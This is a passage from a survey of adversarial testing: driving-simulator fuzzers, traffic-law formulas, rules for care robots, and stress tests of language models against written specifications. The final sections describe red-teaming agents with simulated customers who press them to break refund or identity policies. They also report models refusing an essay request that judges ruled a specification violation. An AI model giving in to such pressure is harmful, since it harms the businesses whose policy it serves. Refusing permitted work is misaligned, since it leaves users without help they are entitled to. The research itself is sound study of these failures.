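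*Comparison with a reference driver* avoids this argument. The tester runs the same scenario with another driver in the car, such as a model of a competent human or an older version of the software, and keeps only the crashes that the reference avoids. The ACAS X comparison with TCAS worked this way. If the reference avoids a crash, the crash was avoidable, at least in the simulator. A crash that the reference does not avoid may still be avoidable, because both drivers may share a weakness. For example, if the reference is as bad as the tested car at noticing cyclists in the dark, the tester would discard the crashes caused by that weakness, even though they are worth examining.

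Testers can also leave the search unchanged and filter its results afterwards by diagnosing what caused each failure. This works with any search tool, but it wastes the simulations that produced the discarded crashes, and the diagnosis can be wrong.

### Other vehicles that decide during the run

Lu and colleagues' tool DynNPC combines limits on the adversary with a filter. (NPC, short for non-player character, is a video-game term used here for the other road users.) Many earlier tools fix the path of every other vehicle before the run starts, so a vehicle may hit the tested car only because the tested car was slower than expected. DynNPC instead selects the other vehicles' manoeuvres during the run. These vehicles obey traffic lights and speed limits, signal before changing lanes, and by default cut in or brake ahead of the tested car only if they are at least 30 metres away. Within these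 limits, DynNPC favours manoeuvres that cross the tested car's expected path. A genetic algorithm sets the weather, the starting positions and whether each vehicle tends to yield, overtake or drive aggressively.

Lu and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0 on a four-lane road and at a crossroads with traffic lights, with up to four vehicles. They ran each tool five times for 12 hours. To decide which violations Apollo had caused, they used a diagnosis tool based on a language model, a second tool that traces the causes of collisions, and manual checks. The table gives averages per run.

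| Tool | Straight road: violations | Caused by Apollo | Crossroads: violations | Caused by Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 245.8 | 36.6 (15%) | not tested | not tested |
| AutoFuzz | 160.6 | 27.6 (17%) | 112.4 | 15.2 (14%) |
| CRISCO | 138.4 | 67.4 (49%) | 104.0 | 33.4 (32%) |
| BehAVExplor | 101.8 | 75.8 (74%) | 84.8 | 47.4 (56%) |
| DynNPC | 190.2 | 153.4 (81%) | 85.0 | 69.8 (82%) |

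On the straight road, AV-Fuzzer reported the most violations, but Apollo had caused only about one in seven of them. Lu and colleagues report that DynNPC raised the share caused by Apollo by 125% on average. Much of that increase comes from comparisons with weaker tools, since the share on the straight road was 81% for DynNPC and 74% for BehAVExplor. However, DynNPC found about twice as many violations caused by Apollo there as BehAVExplor did.

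Many of these violations repeat the same fault. Lu and colleagues grouped them by type, by what the other vehicles did and by the part of Apollo that failed, which gave 20 patterns for DynNPC and 16 for BehAVExplor. DynNPC found every pattern the other tools found. In one pattern, two cars collided ahead of Apollo and stopped. Apollo mistook them for a single obstacle in the next lane, lost track of the car blocking its own lane, and failed to stop in time. In several others, Apollo marked a slowly turning vehicle as one it could ignore, then drove into its side.

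Nearly a fifth of DynNPC's violations were still not Apollo's fault, partly because the 30-metre limit does not depend on speed. Suppose a slow vehicle cuts in 30 metres ahead of the tested car, which is travelling 20 metres per second faster. The tested car closes 10 metres during a half-second reaction, then another 25 metres while braking at 8 metres per second squared, Apollo's limit, until the speeds match. It needs 35 metres to avoid a collision but has only 30. A larger limit removes such cases, but it also removes close cut-ins that a good driver could handle.

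### When every car runs the tested software

Another option is to let the tested software drive all the cars. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* that tests with scripted traffic miss failures that arise when automated vehicles react to each other. For instance, two cars might both swerve to avoid each other and collide, although either would have safely passed a car that held its course.

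The tool EVITA counts *interactions* instead of searching directly for collisions. An interaction is a moment when a car changes its planned path, probably because of something nearby, such as another car or a traffic light. A genetic algorithm looks for scenarios with many interactions, of kinds that earlier scenarios did not produce, and with as few cars as possible. Using fewer cars makes the results easier to understand.

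Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier tool that also fills the road with automated cars but looks for violations directly. They repeated each experiment ten times. With Apollo driving up to five cars on a street in Sunnyvale, California, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, and DoppelTest found 30 of 4 kinds. A kind is a combination of the point of impact, the relative speed and the angle. EVITA also found more kinds of collision on all five highway and suburban maps, where a research planner called FrenetiX drove up to eight cars. Most collisions were at relative speeds of about 10 or 20 kilometres per hour.

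The results give mixed support to the idea behind EVITA. The FrenetiX experiments fit Cavaleri and colleagues' conclusion that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. With Apollo, though, EVITA produced slightly less varied interactions than DoppelTest and still found more kinds of collision, so something else must have helped, perhaps its preference for scenarios with fewer cars.

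Few of EVITA's scenarios were invalid. The worst Apollo run had 29 out of 490, or about 6%. In a valid scenario, every car starts on the road at a legal speed, has enough distance from others in its lane, and can reach its goal without breaking a traffic rule. Validity does not guarantee that the cars could have avoided each collision.

Having Apollo drive both cars makes it easier to assign blame, because a badly scripted driver cannot have caused a collision that follows a fair start. But it also means that both cars drive the same way. Most drivers that an automated car meets today are human, so crashes that need two copies of the same planner may be rare on current roads.

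### Roads that make a car leave its lane

The search-based and fuzz testing workshop (SBFT) holds a competition in which a simulated car drives without other traffic. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes an edition in which six tools designed roads meant to make the car leave its lane. The organisers also limited the adversary by rejecting roads that crossed themselves, turned too sharply or left the map.

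Each tool had three hours per run to test each of two drivers. BeamNG.AI, which knows the whole road in advance, drove at up to 70 kilometres per hour and failed a test if more than 85% of the car was outside the lane. Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images, drove at up to 25 kilometres per hour and failed if more than 10% of the car was outside. Because the speeds and failure thresholds were so different, the failure counts cannot be used to judge which driver is better.

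CRAG, which builds roads from a combinatorial model, won with an average of 43.3 failures per run against BeamNG.AI and 6.0 against Dave-2. RIGAA came second with 30.3 and 4.2. WOGAN generated the most roads against BeamNG.AI, 735.5 per run compared with CRAG's 278.2, but almost half were invalid, and it found only 22.8 failures per run. Spirale averaged fewer than one failure per run against either driver.

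Biagiola and colleagues ranked the tools by the variety of failures they found. They divided failures into cells by the shape of the road and the way the car drove, then took all the cells that any tool had reached and measured what share of them each run covered. Three-hour runs of CRAG, the best tool, averaged only about 11% across the two drivers, even though the car was known to fail.

### Running the same test again

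A simulated failure may also not recur when somebody repeats the test. The seeds in adaptive stress testing prevent this only if every random choice in the simulator comes from the seeded generator. Runs of larger driving systems are harder to reproduce. Apollo's perception, planning and control, for example, run as separate components that exchange messages, and a message that arrives slightly later in the second run may delay the car's braking.

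Lu and colleagues replayed the violations they found to confirm them. In DynNPC's replay, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths and no longer react to the tested car. If the tested car drives slightly differently the second time, a vehicle that originally gave way in time may hit it. Such a replay can therefore miss a real failure or create a false one.

Repeating a failed test once is often not enough to reproduce the failure. A failure that recurs in 30% of runs has a 70% chance of not appearing in a single replay, and nine replays are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it. A search also tends to collect chance failures. If each of 1,000 tests has a 1% chance of failing because of timing, about ten will fail, and if those ten are each replayed once, there is a 90% chance that none will fail again.

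Discarding such failures automatically would be a mistake. Timing varies in real cars as well, and a car that fails once in 100 identical encounters has a serious fault if the encounter is common. Running each failing test many times and reporting how often it fails would give engineers more information than a single confirmation, but would leave less time for new tests.

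## Simulation experiments against traffic law and social rules

A test that checks only for collisions will miss a driverless car that runs red lights at empty junctions. Detecting such violations requires an oracle that checks the car's behaviour against traffic law. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt et al., 2022) expresses Chinese traffic regulations as temporal-logic formulas, then searches for simulated situations in which Baidu's Apollo software breaks them. The paper describes the tool as the first that can generate law-breaking tests.

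### Article 38 as formulas

The formulas describe the road from the driver's seat, with signals such as the colour of the light ahead or whether a stop line lies within a given distance. The same formula therefore works on any map. Article 38 of the regulations covers traffic lights:

- On green, vehicles may pass, but turning vehicles must not hinder pedestrians who are crossing or vehicles going straight.
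- On yellow, vehicles that have already crossed the stop line can continue.
- On red, vehicles must not pass, except to turn right without hindering anyone.

The yellow clause becomes two formulas, slightly simplified here, which must hold at every moment:

$$(\text{yellow} \wedge \text{atLine}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}(\text{speed} > 0.5)$$

$$(\text{yellow} \wedge \text{near} \wedge \neg\,\text{atLine}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}(\text{speed} < 0.5)$$

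*atLine* means the car has reached or passed the line, and *near* means the line is at most 3.5 metres ahead. Speeds are in kilometres per hour. A car on the line must be moving at some point in the next two time steps, and a car just short of it must slow almost to a stop within three time steps.

The article gives none of these numbers. Sun and colleagues note that it does not specify how quickly a car should proceed, so they chose two time steps, which users of the tool can change. They also had to define "hinder". On green, the car must move off unless someone with priority is ahead, and a pedestrian on a crossing counts as ahead if they are within five metres.

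A less obvious choice is that the formula turns a permission into a duty. The article, in their translation, allows a car past the line to continue on yellow, but the formula requires it to continue. The oracle therefore reports a violation when a car waits on the line, even though this clause does not forbid waiting there.

The second formula also constrains the car's speed but not where it stops. Suppose a time step is one second, and the light turns yellow when the car is 3 metres from the line at 30 kilometres per hour. Stopping before the line would take a deceleration of about 11.6 metres per second squared, more than an ordinary car can manage. If the car instead brakes steadily for three seconds, it almost stops in the junction, about 9.5 metres past the line. It still satisfies both formulas if it then moves off within two seconds. Driving straight through would be safer but would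 break the second formula.

### Splitting a law into ways of breaking it

A car can break the yellow-light clause by standing still on the line or by rushing through, and engineers would want to know about both. Sun and colleagues therefore split each formula into a list of separate ways of breaking it. The main rules are:

| Formula | Ways of breaking it |
|---|---|
| a comparison *p* | not *p* |
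| A and B | every way of breaking A, and every way of breaking B |
| A or B | each way of breaking A together with each way of breaking B |
| always A | at some moment, one of the ways of breaking A |
| eventually A | at every moment, the same way of breaking A |

A rule that the speed must always stay at or below 30 in rain or fog can be violated in two ways, by exceeding 30 at some moment in rain or at some moment in fog. The yellow-light clause can be violated in three ways because Sun and colleagues define *atLine* by two signals, one for the stop line and one apparently for the junction itself. The laws they tested can be violated in 82 ways in total.

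Each way of breaking the law is written as a formula, so it has a robustness value. The search now looks for runs that raise this value, because a run that satisfies the formula breaks the law. Scoring each way separately also prevents a large margin in one from hiding a small margin in another.

A genetic algorithm starts with 20 random tests. After each run, it scores the recording against every way of breaking the rules not yet found, and keeps the best test so far for each. When a score reaches zero, it saves the test and drops that way from the search. It then breeds the next 20 tests from the kept ones, favouring those with high scores. Mutation changes positions, speeds, the weather, the time of day, and the types of vehicle and pedestrian. Crossover swaps values of the same kind between two tests, but never positions, because that could create impossible scenes. After 20 generations,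 the search has run 420 tests.

### What Apollo did

Sun and colleagues found 60 legal provisions that constrain a vehicle's behaviour, and could write 57 of them as formulas. The other three, such as the duty in Article 65 to obey the instructions of ferry staff, were too vague. They could test only 24 of the 57. The simulator had no railway crossings or arrow-shaped lights, and Apollo had no sensor to check that the doors were closed. They could not stage any of the 12 provisions on highways.

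Apollo 6.0 broke 14 of the 24, and the older version 5.0 broke 12 of the same 14. Version 6.0 had accidents in 96 tests and version 5.0 in 77. Sun and colleagues mark a violation as involving an accident when both happen in the same run, which does not establish that one caused the other or that Apollo was to blame.

Some of the violations were dangerous. Apollo rushed yellow lights, drove fast in heavy rain and fog, and hit large vehicles while overtaking them. In other runs, it stood still at a green light, or circled without reaching its destination because it failed to change lanes. Sun and colleagues classify this second group as inefficiency, and some of these count as violations only because the formulas require what the law only permits.

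They attribute version 6.0's worse record to a deep-learning model that makes it drive more aggressively. This is plausible, but comparing two releases cannot separate the model's effect from that of everything else that changed.

The experiment also assumed perfect perception. Apollo's perception software was still under development, so, on the vendor's advice, the simulator gave Apollo the exact positions of surrounding objects. The results therefore exclude violations caused by perception errors, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. To rule out chance effects of timing, Sun and colleagues repeated each reported problem at least three times.

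The guided search had only a small advantage over random tests. Across three scenarios and both versions of Apollo, it found an average of 16 to 25 of the 82 ways, while random generation found 15 to 24. The averages over all six combinations were 23 for the guided search and 20 for random generation. Many of the 82 probably cannot occur in a given scenario, which would limit both methods. Conditions such as the colour of a light or the state of an indicator also have no margin, so they give the genetic algorithm little guidance.

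### Violations that match no listed way

Suppose a rule requires the car, at some moment before turning, to be in the turning lane with its indicator on. In symbols this is **F**(*a* ∧ *b*), where *a* means the car is in the turning lane and *b* means the indicator is on.

By the definitions above, "*a* and *b*" has two ways of being broken, "not *a*" and "not *b*". "Eventually" then requires the same one to hold throughout, so the list for the whole rule is

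$$\{\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg a,\ \ \mathbf{G}\,\neg b\ \}$$

which means "never in the lane" and "never indicating". Now suppose the car indicates while it is still in the wrong lane, cancels the indicator, moves into the turning lane and turns. It was never in the lane and indicating at once, so it broke the rule. But it was in the lane at one time and indicating at another, so the run matches neither entry.

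This is consistent with the proposition that Sun and colleagues prove, which is that every run matching a listed way breaks the law. They don't claim that every run that breaks the law matches a listed way. Even a search that found 82 of 82 might therefore have missed violations, which limits what can be concluded from the coverage figure. The published algorithm also saves a test only when the run matches a listed way, so it would discard the run with the late indicator even though that run breaks the law.

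Article 38 doesn't have this problem, because each "eventually" in its formulas contains a single comparison. The problem can arise when a rule requires several conditions to hold together at some moment. One remedy is to add the negation of the whole rule, here **G**(¬*a* ∨ ¬*b*), to every list. The search would then record such runs, but it still couldn't distinguish between them.

### Tests drawn from legal text by language models

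Writing 57 provisions as formulas by hand is slow, and every country has its own traffic laws. *TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's GPT-4 instead. For each traffic rule, the model fills in a form with the weather, the road, the other road users and the behaviour expected of the car. A program then looks for a suitable place on a simulator's map and stages the scene. Each test is therefore designed to create the situation that the rule covers, which avoids most of the vacuous runs that random generation produces.

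Deng and colleagues took 98 rules from the Texas driver handbook and wrote the correct forms themselves for comparison. With a single prompt, GPT-4 filled in 71 forms correctly. Asking it to check its own work raised this to 73, and asking it to replace its wording with terms from a fixed list raised it to 90. Most of that gain probably came from correcting vocabulary, such as "go straight" where the form needed "go forward", rather than from a better understanding of the law. The remaining mistakes concerned the scene. For example, the model sometimes missed that a rule about changing lanes needs a road with several lanes.

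The tests were worse than the 92% success rate for reading rules would suggest, because there were further losses after the reading stage. The simulator could stage only 54 of the 98 rules, even after Deng and colleagues had added road signs and railway tracks. These rules gave 217 test scenarios, of which 10% failed to run. Software engineering students then watched videos of 75 scenarios and compared them with the rules. They judged that 50 matched at least partially, including 23 that matched completely. The simulator caused some of the mismatches, because its wet roads looked merely shaded and its map data labelled most broken lines as solid.

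The tests still exposed problems in all four driving systems. Three of them often failed to give way or to stop at stop signs. The fourth, LAV, had the fewest rule violations (69) and only two collisions, but it timed out 70 times. It tended to stop at junctions even when nothing was in front of it. A car can obey most traffic law by hardly moving, so a legal oracle also needs a functional requirement, such as a time limit.

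TARGET creates a scenario in which a traffic rule applies, but doesn't search for the hardest version of it. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that search. One language model describes the moment of violation, another turns the description into test settings, and a genetic algorithm refines them. The tool groups laws that concern the same stretch of road, because progress towards violating one can help with another. For example, rushing a yellow light and running a red one both happen at the stop line. On Apollo, the tool produced violations of all ten laws tested, in an average of 5.1 minutes each. VioHawk, the best earlier tool, produced violations of nine, in an average of 9.0 minutes each.

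The ten-out-of-ten score counts the laws for which testing found a violation, and does not measure whether the formal versions match the laws. Liu and colleagues give the example of the law that vehicles must not enter a crosswalk while a pedestrian is crossing. Under their combined formula, a violation occurs if a pedestrian is walking while the car is moving inside the crosswalk area, regardless of when the car entered. A car that enters an empty crosswalk and is driving off it when someone steps on at the far end would therefore be in violation, even though it obeyed the law.

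Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, measured a more basic error, matching a law to the wrong situations. They split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and labelled each by hand with the situations it covers, choosing from 227 labels. A fairly small open model, Qwen3-8B, found about 96% of the correct labels when simply prompted, but only 19% of the labels it assigned were correct. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, for example, the model tended to add "intersection" and "crosswalk". Their own method, which learns a short prompt for each label, found 95% of the correct labels, and 76% of the labels it assigned were correct.

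A missing label leaves a law untested in a situation where it applies, and a wrong label is likely to produce false violations because the oracle checks the car against a law that doesn't apply. A quarter of the labels are wrong, which still seems too many for an unsupervised oracle, though larger models may well do better.

Other recent work uses language models to write more of the formal specifications. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the models draft the temporal-logic specifications used to generate the scenarios. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) uses them to translate traffic rules into Prolog, a logic-programming language.

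### Rules with exceptions

Robots that work with people also have to follow norms that no statute contains. Researchers often write these as *SLEEC rules*, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Townsend and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 so that lawyers, philosophers and care staff could write rules without learning logic. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, analyse the standard example, a robot in a nursing home:

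- *When* the user tells the robot to open the curtains, *then* the robot should open them,
- *unless* the user is undressed, in which case the robot leaves them closed and explains why,
- *unless* the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens them.

The "unless" clauses are *defeaters*, conditions that cancel the preceding response and may replace it with another. The language also has deadlines ("within 30 minutes") and fallbacks ("otherwise") that apply when the robot misses a deadline.

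"Unless" is easy to misread. Troquard and colleagues use the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". It seems to imply that she stays away if she is in Rome, but one can add without contradiction that she may then attend remotely. They therefore read "A unless B" only as "if not B, then A", which leaves open what happens when B is true. The words "in which case" settle that part. If the user asks for the curtains to be opened, the rule comes to:

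| User | Robot's duty |
|---|---|
| dressed | open |
| undressed, not highly distressed | keep closed and explain |
| undressed, highly distressed | open |

### Checking the rules and testing the robot

When several people write rules, some of the rules will clash. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, present a tool that translates a set of rules into logic and checks it for several problems:

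- *Conflict.* Some rules can never apply without a clash, while others clash only in certain situations. In one rule set, a smoke alarm obliges the robot to call the emergency services within 300 seconds, but another rule blocks the call when a person is on the floor and has not agreed to it. The robot cannot obey both if the alarm sounds at that moment.
- *Redundancy.* A rule adds nothing because the others already imply it.
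- *Insufficiency.* The robot can obey every rule and still do something that the authors wanted to prevent. The curtain rule alone is insufficient in this sense, because it does not cover a user who undresses after the curtains are open.
- *Over-restriction.* The robot cannot do its job without breaking a rule.

In an early trial, eight people, among them a lawyer, an ethicist and a doctor, wrote 233 rules, and the tool found 40 problems.

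A logic checker can miss conflicts that are obvious to people. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give the example of two rules for a low battery, one to mute notifications and one to send the user a warning, which a logic checker treats as unrelated actions. The researchers use GPT-4 to suggest which actions exclude each other, filter the suggestions for logical consistency, and ask people to review those that remain.

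None of these checks involves a robot. Even if the rules are flawless, a robot can break them, for instance by mistaking a bathrobe for a coat in its camera image. An adversarial test of the curtain rule would vary the user's clothing, the lighting and the moment of the request to find a run in which the robot opens the curtains when it shouldn't. Very little work of this kind seems to exist. In April 2026, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, still called the implementation and testing of SLEEC rules largely unexplored.

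Their own contribution is a program that monitors a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre and corrects its behaviour to fit nine SLEEC rules. They report that this worked in simulation and on a real robot, with negligible delay. Such enforcement may prevent violations, but it doesn't test for situations in which it would fail, and it depends on the same sensors and rules.

One of the nine rules shows why such a search would be useful. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them. If it has already done that, it asks how they are, and if they have a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues intend the last step to apply only after encouragement. The robot would therefore obey the rule if it showed the next exercise to a patient who had completed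 every repetition in pain. De Sanctis and colleagues accept that the robot's main program has to handle severe problems separately.

### Ranked rules

When rules conflict, one solution is to rank them, as Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019 with *rulebooks*. A rulebook measures how badly a run breaks each rule and puts the rules in order of priority, although it can leave some pairs unranked. In the strictest version, called lexicographic, the run that breaks the top rule less is better, and the next rule matters only in a tie. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses this kind of ranking to choose a car's path.

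Ranking the rules resolves the contradiction between the yellow-light formula and the engineers' braking limit of 3 metres per second squared. The car should brake at 3.6 metres per second squared if the law ranks higher, and drive on if the braking limit does. Breaking one of the two rules is then no longer a fault in itself. The car commits a violation only if a better run was available, so the oracle has to find the best available run, which takes much more computation than checking a formula.

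A strict order of priority among rules can also produce odd behaviour. Suppose a lorry has broken down in the car's lane, and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line. If the rule about the line ranks above the one about delay, the car waits for as long as the lorry stays there. If delay ranks higher, the car crosses the line even to save one second. A rulebook can avoid both outcomes by ranking "no delay over two minutes" above the line and shorter delays below it, but whoever writes it then has to choose the two-minute threshold. Sun and colleagues make a different criticism, that rulebooks don't offer a natural way to write down the laws themselves.

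### Whether a formula can hold a norm

A more general objection to all of this work is that laws and customs use words such as "hinder", "safely" and "distressed" so that people can judge each case on its facts, whereas writing a formula means deciding every case beforehand. Like Rule 163 of the Highway Code, the German rule on safe following distance omits figures that a formula needs, so the formal version in *SanDRA* (2025) has to add how hard each vehicle can brake.

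Adversarial testing makes this objection more serious. A guided search approaches the boundary of the formula, where a car moves off after slightly more than two time steps instead of slightly less. LawBreaker stops pursuing a way of breaking the law as soon as its score reaches zero, so many of the violations it saves may be marginal, and marginal cases are where a judge is most likely to disagree with the formula.

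Defenders of formal rules can reply that a test needn't settle the marginal cases. A tester could set one limit for clearly acceptable behavior and another for clearly unacceptable behavior, and have a person judge everything in between. For the yellow light, the limits might be two seconds and ten. The tester could also continue the search past zero to look for the worst violation. A car that stands on the line for a minute breaks the rule on any reasonable reading, unless something is blocking its way.

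Formulas also have the advantage that anyone can inspect them. A human examiner must also decide how long is too long, but may never state the figure. Sun and colleagues published their formulas, so a reader can notice that "can continue" has become "must continue" and disagree.

Defeaters, which express exceptions to rules, are another way to restore judgement, but they cover only the exceptions that somebody thought of, as the patient in pain shows. People may have to resolve some conflicts. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a health monitor whose wearer withdraws consent to full tracking during outdoor monitoring, so one rule stops the tracking and another requires it. Its method lets the people concerned decide what should give way and keeps a record of the reasons.

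In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) argue that yes-or-no logic is too coarse for such terms, and replace it with degrees between 0 and 1. In their version of the curtain rule, the user sets how much each kind of clothing counts towards being dressed. A top might count 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a nightgown 0.8 and socks 0.1, with a threshold of 0.8. A top and trousers add up to 0.9, so the user is dressed, but a top and socks add up to only 0.5. More socks do not raise the total, because only the highest value in each category counts.

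The robot still has to open the curtains or leave them closed, so a threshold turns the degrees into a yes or no. This seems acceptable for clothing, because the person whose privacy is at stake supplies the numbers. It is less convincing for distress, which Assadi and Inverardi estimate from age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate counts as fully high only above 180. Someone crying quietly may have a normal pulse, so these measurements could miss distress that a carer would notice at once.

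Degrees would still be useful to a tester because they give "dressed" a margin that a search can follow. However, the search will then collect cases where the user is dressed to degree 0.79, and whether these count as violations depends on a number that the user might have set differently on another day.

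## Experiments on language-model agents with written rules

Companies that build or use language models write many of their requirements in ordinary prose. OpenAI publishes a long document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. An airline gives its chatbot a refund policy, and a security tester tells an agent which computers it may attack. (An agent here is a language model that can also act, for example by changing a booking or running commands.) Testers rarely turn these texts into formulas, so the oracle, often another language model, has to interpret the prose.

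Experimenters cannot compute a robustness value without a formula, so they need another way to guide the search for tests worth running. They have used disagreement between models, the agent's replies to a persistent customer, and records of earlier incidents.

### A stress test for a model specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in the specification as well as in the models. They started from 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that earlier researchers had found in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write, for each pair, a user request that no answer could meet while fully satisfying both values. In one example, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will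 halve IT costs, with no caveats. Each request also had two variants in which the user leaned towards one value or the other. Discarding refusals and unfinished attempts left over 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described seven possible strategies, ranging from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and an automatic step matched every answer to one of them. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve numbers, for whichever of the two values divides the models more:

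$$D = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{SD}\big(r_1^{v}, \dots, r_{12}^{v}\big)$$

If six answers score 5 on a value and six score 1, *D* is at least 2. The researchers counted a *D* of 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to score three or more points apart. Of 300,000 sufficiently distinct scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Disagreement between the models is a convenient signal because nobody has to decide which answer is right. The researchers produced all the scenarios before collecting the models' answers and then used disagreement to pick from them, so this was a very large screening exercise rather than a guided search.

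Models from different companies have different rules to follow, so some disagreement between them is expected. The researchers checked compliance only for OpenAI's five models, using the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification public at the time. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) each read the whole document, the request and one answer, and ruled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed unless a majority found it compliant, so failures include answers judged ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

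| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

### How far the judges agreed

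These percentages depend on the judges. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1%, Gemini to 36.5% and o3 to 35.5%. Two judges gave the same verdict 72% of the time on average, which sounds better than it is. Judges who objected at random to 40% of answers, the average rate here, would still agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of them. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved:

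$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Researchers usually call 0.42 moderate.

Most of the judges' disagreements were about what the specification means. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, but Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. The Model Spec requires accuracy but apparently leaves open whether an omission can violate that requirement, so the case would be useful to the people who write it.

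The ambiguity is a serious problem for counting violations, though. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, the figure for joint failures is 9.7% under majority voting but 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer. o3 was also one of the five models under test, so it helped judge its own answers. Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the judges were right, because models trained on similar text may misread a clause in the same way. Checking this would require comparing their verdicts with those of the people who wrote the specification.

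### Whether a joint failure points to the specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues argue that if five models respond in very different ways and every response fails, the specification itself probably has a fault, because at least one model should have passed if the text were clear and consistent. They describe requests for risky information that might have a legitimate research use. A model that helps may breach the safety rules, and one that refuses breaches the rule to "assume best intentions".

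The five models fail together more often than chance would explain. If they failed equally often and independently, each would have to fail in 29% of scenarios for 82.1% of scenarios to contain at least one failure, and all five would fail together in about 0.2%. They actually fail together in 5.1%, so something the five answers have in common must be causing the joint failures.

When the judges find that all five models violated the specification, the cause could be the specification, the models' training or the judges themselves. For example, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges counted this as a violation because, under the Model Spec, models should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The Model Spec also includes a similar example about a tobacco company, in which the model should help. Zhang, Sleight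 and colleagues see a tension in the specification, but it seems at least as likely that the five models, all from one company, share a habit that the specification forbids. The judges could also have misread a clause, in which case they would probably misread it for all five answers.

The rise from 1.1% to 5.1% in the table is also weaker support for the argument than it seems, because failures of every kind are more common where models disagree. Among scenarios with at least one failure, joint failures made up 4.6% of the random ones (11 of 239) and 6.2% of those where OpenAI's models disagreed (51 of 821), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Disagreement seems to be a good way to find difficult requests, but these figures don't show that it is especially good for finding requests with no acceptable answer.

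A more direct test would be to search for an answer that passes. For the yellow light, a short calculation proved that no way of driving could satisfy both the formula and the braking limit, and logic checkers can find some conflicts between SLEEC rules. Conflicts between rules written in prose can't be proved this way, but a person could try to write a compliant answer with the specification at hand, or a model could generate a few hundred candidates. If one passes, the scenario was difficult but not impossible. OpenAI could also reword the suspect clause and rerun the same scenarios to see whether the joint failures disappear.

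Some of the disagreement between models may not reflect settled differences. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with the choices they make in concrete dilemmas. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. For one large Llama model, allowing those answers raised the correlation between stated values and forced choices from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. A model pushed into taking a side may therefore have only a weak preference for it. In the stress test, the models could answer freely, but many requests were written to push them. Asking one model the same question several times would show how much its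 answers vary, and that variation could be compared with the disagreement between models.

### Customers who press for an exception

A company's service policy is easier to test against than the principles in the model-specification test, which compete with each other. In *τ-bench*, a widely used benchmark, a language model plays a customer and the agent under test has tools for changing a shop's or airline's records. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains, the agent succeeds only if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and its replies contain the required information. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), the verdict is clear because the benchmark gives the policy authority over the customer's wishes, so any departure from the policy is an error.

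In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) replaced the customers in τ-bench, who are not trying to cheat, with customers who are. To find out what would count as a violation, they ran an agent without a policy on the 50 airline tasks, compared its actions with the correct ones, and inspected the differences by hand. In 20 tasks, the customer wanted something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must verify the customer's identity before sensitive actions, which gave 30 more tasks.

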